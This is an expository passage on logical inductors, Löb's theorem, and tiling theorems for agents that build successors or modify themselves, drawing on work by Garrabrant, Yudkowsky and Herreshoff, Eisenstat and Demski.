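An inductor over PA therefore cannot test whether PA is consistent. The price of Con(PA)(n) on day n approaches $1 if PA is consistent, but it could also do so if PA is inconsistent, because the criterion then allows any prices. Anyone could find the contradiction in the list of theorems without looking at the prices.

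If its base theory is consistent, the inductor can test other theories. For any theory T whose axioms a program can list, the price of Con(T)(n) on day n approaches $1 if T is consistent and $0 if it is not. A weak base theory is preferable because this guarantee depends on the base theory's consistency. With ZFC as the base theory, for example, the guarantee about PA holds only if ZFC is consistent, which is a lot to assume in order to test PA.

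Robinson arithmetic is strong enough for an inductor over it to come to trust PA and ZFC if they are consistent. The guarantee assumes only that the seven axioms of Robinson arithmetic are consistent, which PA proves. Someone who doubts induction might still reject that proof and the proofs of the theorems about inductors, since both use induction.

### Is it enough that the method is reliable?

Some philosophers think that a method can give knowledge even if its user cannot show that it works. For example, people learn the temperature from a thermometer without knowing how it works. In 1976 Alvin Goldman proposed that a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it and nothing else in the person's mind undermines it. Paseau observes that this account allows knowledge of mathematics without proof. Suppose that PA is consistent and that an inductor over PA now prices finite consistency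 statements accurately. On Goldman's account, its beliefs in those statements could be knowledge, although a reasoner limited to PA could not prove that PA is consistent.

A thermometer can be wrong, though, and comparing it with another one may reveal this. No similar check would reveal a mistake in an inductor's trust in its own base theory, because the criterion would be satisfied even if that theory were inconsistent. Robert Nozick proposed that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Paseau notes that this condition is awkward to apply to mathematics, where truths are usually thought to hold in every possible situation. The condition still distinguishes an inductor's trust in other theories from its trust in its own base theory. An inductor with a consistent base theory would eventually have to correct its prices if it trusted an inconsistent theory,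 but it would not have to if the inconsistent theory were its own base theory.

A second difficulty affects trust in other theories too. Reliability normally means being right most of the time in the cases that come up. But a logical inductor would still meet the logical induction criterion if someone replaced its prices for the first 10^100 days with random numbers. Meeting the criterion is therefore no evidence that a price on any of those days is accurate. Such evidence would have to come from a result about the particular algorithm or a record of how accurate its earlier prices were.

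### From accepting a theory to accepting its consistency

People who accept PA usually feel no need for such a record, because they think accepting the axioms already commits them to the consistency of PA. Walter Dean calls this the implicit commitment thesis and criticizes it. *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) defends a version of it for theories that are mathematically certain, meaning there are no mathematical grounds for doubting them. Brauer's example is Robinson arithmetic.

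Brauer's premise is that if φ follows from some axioms, then any reason to doubt φ is also a reason to doubt the axioms. Suppose someone is certain of the axioms of S but has mathematical grounds for doubting the sentence "if S proves φ, then φ". Then in some plausible scenario, S would prove φ but φ would be false. Some axiom of S would also be false in that scenario, but there are no grounds for doubting any axiom. So this person can be certain of "if S proves φ, then φ" for every φ. Logicians call these sentences reflection principles. When φ is 0=1, the principle is equivalent to the consistency of S.

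The same argument applies to the stronger theory that adds these principles to S, and so on. Brauer infers that nobody can be certain that a given program lists all and only the mathematically certain sentences. Anyone certain of this would also be certain that the listed theory is consistent, but that theory does not prove its own consistency.

Dean objects that some views of arithmetic justify one theory and nothing stronger. William Tait described a finitist who can accept each axiom of primitive recursive arithmetic but lacks the general concept of a function, and so cannot recognize the theory as a whole. Daniel Isaacson argued that understanding the natural numbers is enough to justify PA, while seeing that PA is consistent requires the further concept of a proof. Brauer replies that the thesis applies only to people who accept a theory under a description of all its axioms, which Tait's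 finitist cannot do. Brauer concedes to Isaacson that these people also need the general concept of a proof, but points out that thousands of students acquire it every year.

An inductor over PA is in a similar position to Tait's finitist. It becomes certain of every axiom in the limit, but if PA is sound, it doesn't become certain that PA is consistent. By non-dogmatism, it becomes certain of a reflection principle only if PA proves the principle. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ" only when it proves φ. So the inductor doesn't acquire the commitment that Brauer describes.

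A logical inductor over PA comes to accept reflection principles that limit the length of the proof. For every φ and k, PA proves "if PA proves φ in k or fewer symbols, then φ". If such a proof exists, PA proves φ, and the conditional follows. If none exists, PA can prove this by a finite search, and the conditional again follows. By provability induction, the prices of any efficiently computable sequence of these sentences approach $1 if PA is consistent.

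Brauer doubts that the argument from certainty extends to theories that people believe with less than certainty. If it did, nobody could be justified in believing an inconsistent theory, but Frege seems to have had good reasons for his axioms before Russell showed him that they were inconsistent. For theories believed with less than certainty, Leon Horsten and Graham Leigh defend a weaker claim, that anyone who accepts a theory is entitled to accept its reflection principles. One argument for this entitlement is that relying on a theory in research presupposes its consistency, so people may take its consistency for granted without evidence.

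A more practical version of the argument is that relying on an inconsistent theory would be pointless, since everything follows from a contradiction. Brauer replies that some inconsistent theories may be safe to use, because all their proofs of a contradiction are too long for anyone to carry out. Practical reliance therefore requires only a finite consistency statement with a large enough limit on proof length. If the statement is true, an inductor over Robinson arithmetic will eventually give it a price near $1, without first accepting the theory.

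## Can an agent trust a successor on these grounds?

An agent that builds a more capable successor, or rewrites its own program, must rely on reasoning it has not yet seen. If the successor acts on proofs, the agent needs grounds to expect that what the successor proves will be true. A proof that the successor's theory is reliable would provide those grounds, but by Löb's theorem, an agent that uses the same theory cannot prove this.

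### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

The previous section mentioned Löb's theorem for PA. It holds for every theory T that meets the conditions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. With □φ again standing for "T proves φ",

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

This follows from Gödel's theorem. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Then T with the added axiom not-φ proves that T does not prove φ. A contradiction in this extended theory would give a proof of φ in T by reductio, so the extended theory proves its own consistency. Gödel's theorem then implies that the extended theory is inconsistent, so T proves φ.

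In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a consequence for agents that act only on proof. Suppose an agent wants to open a safe, and enters a combination only after proving in T that it opens the safe. Finding the combination takes a long calculation, so the agent considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule. If the successor enters 417, the agent can infer that T proves "417 opens the safe". The agent must also be able to conclude from this that 417 does open the safe, and likewise for every other combination the successor might enter.

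Suppose 417 is wrong. If T proved "if T proves that 417 opens the safe, then it does", then by Löb's theorem T would prove that 417 opens the safe. But T can refute this by doing the calculation, so T would be inconsistent. The agent therefore can't rule out that the successor will prove a falsehood and enter 417, even though both follow the same rule.

The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. If its own theory is T plus all the sentences □φ → φ, it can prove that whatever a successor proves in T is true. But that successor can only approve successors with theories weaker than T. Each replacement can therefore prove less than the one before, and an agent that started 999 such steps above PA would be down to PA after 999 replacements.

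The obstacle applies only to proofs that the agent has not seen. The agent can check a finished proof line by line, and it can approve a successor if it can predict everything the successor will do. But an agent that could predict all this would have little need of a successor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with the "Vingean Principle", that an account of trust must allow for successors whose actions the agent cannot predict.

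A limit on proof length helps only a little. PA proves reflection principles restricted to proofs of at most k symbols, so an agent could approve a successor that uses only proofs that short. But when φ is a false claim about the safe, such a principle yields a finite consistency statement for PA, and proofs of these statements get longer as a power of k. The agent would therefore need a longer proof to allow its successor longer proofs. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited memory and speed, and uses it to show how they can cooperate by proving things about each other.

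*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that Löb's theorem also makes standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent once the agent can form self-referential sentences. Many of these logics assume that whatever an agent knows is true. That assumption is □φ → φ with □ read as "the agent knows", so by Löb's theorem the agent would know everything, including 0=1. Logics of belief allow false beliefs and assume only that the agent never believes a contradiction. This is still □φ → φ for the case where φ is 0=1, so Löb's theorem again yields 0=1. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the problem.

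*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) offers two solutions that still rely on proof. In one, the successor may think but not act, so the first agent only has to accept its judgment that a particular action is permitted. For a machine that rewrites its own program, this could mean protecting some parts of the program from changes. The other solution lets the successor act and adds a notion of assertibility to the agent's formal system, so that the agent reasons about what it may assert instead of what is true.

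### What changes when proof gives way to probability

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. A logical inductor shows how the theorem fails. Löb's proof uses a sentence equivalent to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Taking φ to be 0=1 and replacing "provable" with "priced at 95 cents or more on day n" gives a sentence that is true if and only if its price on day n is below 95 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of such a sentence on day n approaches 95 cents as n grows, so closely that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side of 95 cents it will fall on, while the price of 0=1 still goes to zero.

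*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) makes a similar point about programs that estimate quantities from arguments weaker than proofs. Suppose such a program learns that an argument for X being large exists, without seeing it. If the program trusts itself, it should raise its estimate of X immediately. Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent this, although the paper cautions that nobody yet understands these programs clearly enough to investigate this rule properly.

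The theorems on consistency already give a logical inductor a form of trust in a successor. Suppose the agent's inductor receives theorems of PA, and the successor reasons in ZFC, which is stronger. There is now a new safe every day, and a fast program writes out the calculation that determines each combination. For the nth safe, the successor searches for a ZFC proof of at most 10^n symbols that some combination is right, and it enters a combination only if it finds such a proof.

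If ZFC is consistent, the successor never enters a wrong combination, because a finite calculation would show that the combination was wrong and expose a contradiction in ZFC. For each n, PA proves that the successor doesn't enter a wrong combination on the nth safe, since the successor's search can be run to the end. By provability induction, the probability the agent assigns on day n to the claim that it does approaches zero. The agent comes to expect the successor to avoid wrong combinations without knowing which combinations it will enter, as the Vingean principle requires. The successor's theory doesn't have to be weaker than the agent's.

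The successor needs a sound theory for claims that no finite calculation refutes. Suppose it reasons in PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", and is told to search for a contradiction in PA and open the safe when it finds one. It would prove that this plan succeeds, but the search would never end. The inductor would be right to trust that this theory is consistent, but the agent would still be left with a bad plan.

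An agent that builds one successor also has to decide on a particular day, but no program can calculate, for every theory, the day from which the inductor's prices are reliable. The theorems suit an agent that keeps delegating forever and can tolerate being wrong for a while.

Even accurate prices don't determine what the agent should do. It has to compare the consequences of building a successor with those of carrying on alone, and it will observe only the consequences of the option it chooses.

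### Trust in one's own later beliefs

The theorems on consistency concern an inductor's forecasts about a search for contradictions. An agent that plans to think longer before acting needs instead to trust the prices that its own inductor will have later. Garrabrant and colleagues prove in their self-trust theorem that an inductor has this kind of trust. Roughly, if the inductor learned that it would later give φ a probability above 95%, it would now give φ a probability of at least about 95%.

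The exact statement uses two quantities. Let 1(φ) be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Let Ind(x > p) be 0 when x is at most p, and let it rise in a straight line to 1 as x goes from p to p + δ, for some small margin δ. Take an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ_n and of margins δ_n. Let f(n) be a later day that a program can calculate fast enough. The thresholds p_n may vary from day to day and depend continuously on the market's prices. Then

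E_n(1(φ_n) × Ind(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p_n)) ≳ p_n × E_n(Ind(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p_n)),

where ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right only by an amount that goes to zero as n grows.

Suppose the threshold is 0.95, and on day n the inductor gives a 20% probability to the later price of φ_n being clearly above 95 cents. The right side is then 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, so the inductor must give a probability of at least about 19% to "φ_n is true and its later price is high". The current price of φ_n can still be only 30 cents, because the inductor gives a high later price only a 20% probability.

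The theorem follows from a more general one about a weight that the inductor fixes on the later day. The inductor's expectation of the weight times a quantity comes to agree with its expectation of the weight times its later estimate of that quantity. When the quantity is 1(φ_n) and the weight is Ind(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p_n), the later estimate is above p_n wherever the weight is above zero, which gives the inequality.

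Because Ind rises gradually, the theorem makes an exception for self-referential sentences. Let φ_n be the sentence "on day f(n), my price will be below 50 cents". If its price that day is 50 cents or more, φ_n is false, so an inductor would be wrong to take such a price as a sign that φ_n is at least 50% likely. Instead, the inductor's price for "φ_n is true and its later price is at least 50 cents" goes to zero. With a sharp threshold, the theorem would be false for these sentences. With a margin of one cent, a later price of 50.01 cents has a weight of only 1%, so the sentence is no longer a counterexample. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this weaker theorem more desirable, since an inductor should be able to do better than its later self on such paradoxes.

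If the probability of a high later price shrinks towards zero, both sides of the inequality in the self-trust theorem do too, and the inequality then implies little about the conditional probability. The theorem also concerns a single inductor at two different times, so it doesn't cover a successor that runs a different inductor with different prices.

### Eisenstat's tiling theorem

Demski and colleagues say that a property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it over time. Sam Eisenstat proved a tiling theorem for agents that choose their actions with a logical inductor, and an online forum post presents the theorem and explains why it is hard to extend.

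The agent takes action 0 or 1 on every turn, forever. A utility function assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each infinite sequence of actions. The function is continuous, so the first t actions determine the value to within a margin that shrinks to zero as t grows. Since later actions matter less and less, the theorem rescales the utility on each turn to keep the difference between actions from vanishing. On turn t, the agent compares the expected utility of its past actions followed by 0 with that of its past actions followed by 1, and takes the action with the higher expected utility. The traders in its market have access to the list of past actions.

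Let B be any plan whose actions an efficient program can compute. The theorem states that, in the limit, the agent expects to do at least as well by choosing its own actions as by following B for a fixed number of steps and then choosing for itself again.

The proof goes one step at a time. On the present turn the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, so it expects to do no better by following B for one step. If it had followed B for one step and were considering a second, it would again expect its own best action to do at least as well as the one in B. Its current expectations agree with what it expects to expect later, so it already judges that following B for the second step is no better. The same argument applies to each further step, up to the fixed number.

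It needs an assumption about what the agent expects after following B. The expected utility of "I take whichever action I choose" must approach that of the particular action the agent would choose. This convergence must be fast enough, and it must hold even if someone replaced the last few actions in the agent's record with any others. According to the post, most reasonable environments meet the condition for the agent's true history. The condition can fail in an environment that simulates the agent and punishes whatever it does. If the action taken always earns 0 and the other would have earned 1, the agent expects 0 from acting as it chooses but 1/2 from each particular action.

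Altered histories are harder because the agent learns little about situations it never encounters. Rewriting its own program is an extreme case, since the agent has never done it.

The restriction on B is also severe. The proof replaces "the action that B recommends" with an explicit 0 or 1, so the agent must be able to compute B's actions in advance. B can't respond to the environment in ways that are hard to simulate, or consult the inductor's future prices, though a successor worth building would probably do both. The post concludes that a proof that unpacks another algorithm into a list of actions will not extend to algorithms about as powerful as the agent.

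Forgetting causes a further problem. Suppose the agent considers a long period of following B, and its later self will have forgotten the early part. The later self would assume it had acted as usual, so its opinion would be about a history in which the agent never switched to B. The present agent could not use that opinion to judge the switch.

The theorem also covers only a fixed number of steps. Extending it to plans that get longer with t would require more and more approximate equalities to hold at once. If the tth equality took 2^t days to become accurate and the proof needed a new one every day, there might never be a day on which enough of them held. The post compares this to a swimmer and a distant island that keeps receding. The swimmer believes that anyone who kept swimming would reach it, but stays on shore for fear of giving up on the way. If the chance of carrying on at each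 stroke were 99.9%, the chance of completing 1,000 strokes would be about 37%.

### Actions that the agent never takes

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that missing feedback can make an agent choose badly even when the choice is trivial. The agent can take $5 or $10, and its utility is the amount it takes. It uses a logical inductor to estimate its utility given each action and chooses the action with the higher estimate. With some logical inductors, the agent takes $5 every time.

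In such an inductor, one trader has most of the money and bets that taking $10 would yield less than taking $5. The bets are void if the agent does not take $10. They keep the market's estimate for taking $10 low, so the agent takes $5, and the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets every day. The market satisfies the logical induction criterion, but the agent never finds out that $10 is better. An inductor could similarly keep a low estimate for "I build the successor" forever, as long as the agent never built one.

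The agent can avoid this by exploring, which means taking each action at random a small fraction of the time. The false bets then lose money, and the agent learns to take $10 except when it is exploring. But a random action could be disastrous, and a deliberate choice may have consequences that a random one lacks. Suppose the agent also gets a much larger reward if the market predicts that it will take $5. The market can't predict when the agent will explore, so exploring never changes the prediction. The agent learns that taking $10 always pays $5 more, so it takes $10 and misses the larger reward.

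A second problem arises even when the predictor is far more powerful than the agent. Suppose the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss that the predictor cannot see, then chooses between $5 and $10. On heads, it also receives a $100 bonus if the predictor expects that it would have taken $5 on tails. The best plan before the toss is to take $10 on heads and $5 on tails, which is worth $57.50 on average, while always taking $10 is worth $10. But once the agent sees tails, it can no longer win the bonus, so it takes $10. Before the toss, it would therefore prefer to replace itself with an agent that follows the better plan, which means that an agent using a logical inductor in this way does not even approve of its own decision rule.

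### Tiling for updateless agents

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, handles problems like the coin toss by recommending the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning anything. Demski and colleagues illustrate it with a predictor that tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $10 on heads. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Committing to pay is worth $45 on average, so an updateless agent pays on heads, even though by then it only loses $10 by doing so.

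Demski and colleagues prove that such agents do not strictly prefer to modify themselves, in results they describe as mathematical sketches. They want to know when an AI system's safety properties would survive its ability to modify itself. An agent using UDT 1.1, one version of the theory, chooses its whole policy at once, with a response for every possible observation. The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes that a policy's expected utility depends only on the resulting behavior, not on whether self-modification produced it. Under this assumption, every policy that includes self-modification has an equally good counterpart without it.

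This proof is short because the agent makes a single decision and never has to trust a later one. Demski and colleagues find it unsatisfying for that reason, and turn to UDT 1.0, which chooses one response at a time without knowing the others. UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent twice chooses between a red and a green button, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, red is the better choice now. Such an agent would have a reason to change itself, so a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to assume that such cases don't arise. The main theorem makes five assumptions.

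| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A self-modifying action fixes one response, to a different observation, and that response does not modify the agent further |
| Fine-grained fairness | Forcing a response is worth as much as an ordinary action that looks the same from outside, if the agent gives that response anyway |
| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects its later calculation of the best response to do at least as well as the best response it could name now |
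| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the later response it finds best by itself also belongs to the best pair of actions |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it may not know what it will choose |

The proof starts with an arbitrary self-modification. By fairness, it is worth the same as an ordinary action now and a certain response later, and that pair is worth no more than the best possible pair. By the assumption of faith, the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the later response to its own calculation. Coordination and knowledge of the decision procedure imply that the agent will act on this calculation anyway. So the best ordinary action is worth at least as much as the self-modification.

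The agent approves its later choice without predicting it, which satisfies the Vingean principle. But faith in joint argmax requires the agent to estimate the value of its future decision as accurately as if it already knew the decision. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The theorem also shows only that the agent does not strictly prefer self-modification, so it may choose either when a modification and an ordinary action are equally good.

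Demski and colleagues propose logical induction as a starting point for dropping these idealizations, but explain that it is not yet enough, because an updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. The agent should therefore act on later information when doing so helps. In the payment example, suppose the coin is biased and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those same tosses, the agent should pay when the probability of heads is below 10/11.

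It is also unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. Demski and colleagues suggest treating the agent's complete set of prices as the observation, but a sentence that lists every price on a given day is longer than any sentence the inductor prices that day. Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that extends its probabilities to such long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this modification, together with some further conditions, would yield a tiling theorem.

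### Dropping logical omniscience

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* pursues this by letting the agent make errors. It shows that if the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε, then no self-modification looks better than the best ordinary action by more than ε, because the error does not grow in the rest of the proof.

The agent then learns from experience. It keeps a record of how well recommended actions have paid compared with what their recommendations promised. If ε_t is its error in round t, the paper proves, under conditions on how well the agent tracks its rewards, that

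(ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_T) / T → 0 as T → ∞.

The errors in the other steps of the proof also average out to zero, and so does the agent's preference for modifying itself. This also requires assuming that the agent's response to one observation carries no information about its response to another. The paper gives two ways to avoid this assumption. The agent can restrict itself to situations that pass a test it can carry out, at the risk of missing the best outcome overall. Or it can commit to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently. The fairness assumption lets it test the ordinary equivalent of a self-modification without making any irreversible change.

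The average can go to zero even if the agent strongly prefers to modify itself in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, since only seven of the first million rounds are of this kind. But a single irreversible modification could be enough to remove the property that was supposed to last. Exploration also carries the risks described above, and an agent that acts only once can't use it. The paper leaves open the case of a successor that runs its own inductor, where the agent would have to compare two systems of prices.

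### Is there an obstacle at all?

Another forum post argues that the Löbian obstacle comes from asking a formal system to prove that its symbols are correctly connected to the world, which no formal system can do. The symbols have no meaning until someone makes that connection. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling can reason flawlessly from its rules and still be wrong about a real game. Any agent that acts on its own proofs already assumes that they are true of its surroundings, and according to the post, the same assumption covers proofs in that logic from anyone else, including a successor. The post says the agent should hold this assumption as a belief outside the logic, test it against experience, and revise the logic or its interpretation when a prediction fails.

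A commenter replied that this only moves the problem. Call the logic L, and let L′ be L together with the belief that L is sound. An agent that reasons in L′ can trust a successor that reasons in L, but not one that also believes L is sound, so it still can't trust an equal. The post's author answered that the successor's other beliefs don't matter if it acts only on proofs in L. The commenter objected that the first agent would then also have to act only on proofs in L, and that L does not prove that delegating is safe.

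They also disagreed about what trust means. The author held that a definition under which an agent fails to trust itself must be wrong, while the commenter took trust to mean willingness to rely on someone for critical tasks. The commenter later regretted insisting on this definition, and noted that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had said only that Löb's theorem naively seems to present an obstacle.

Both sides accept Löb's theorem. The proposal avoids its consequence by letting the agent act on an assumption it has not proved, which changes the rule that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered. This change is reasonable, and agents that act on probabilities make a similar one. But the proposal does not specify how strongly the agent must believe in soundness before it delegates, or how it should weigh that belief against the harm a mistake could do.

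Testing soundness by experience is also limited, because a test can expose a false claim only if a finite calculation can refute it. If PA is consistent, PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" would pass every such test, because its false axiom never leads to a false prediction about any particular step of a search.
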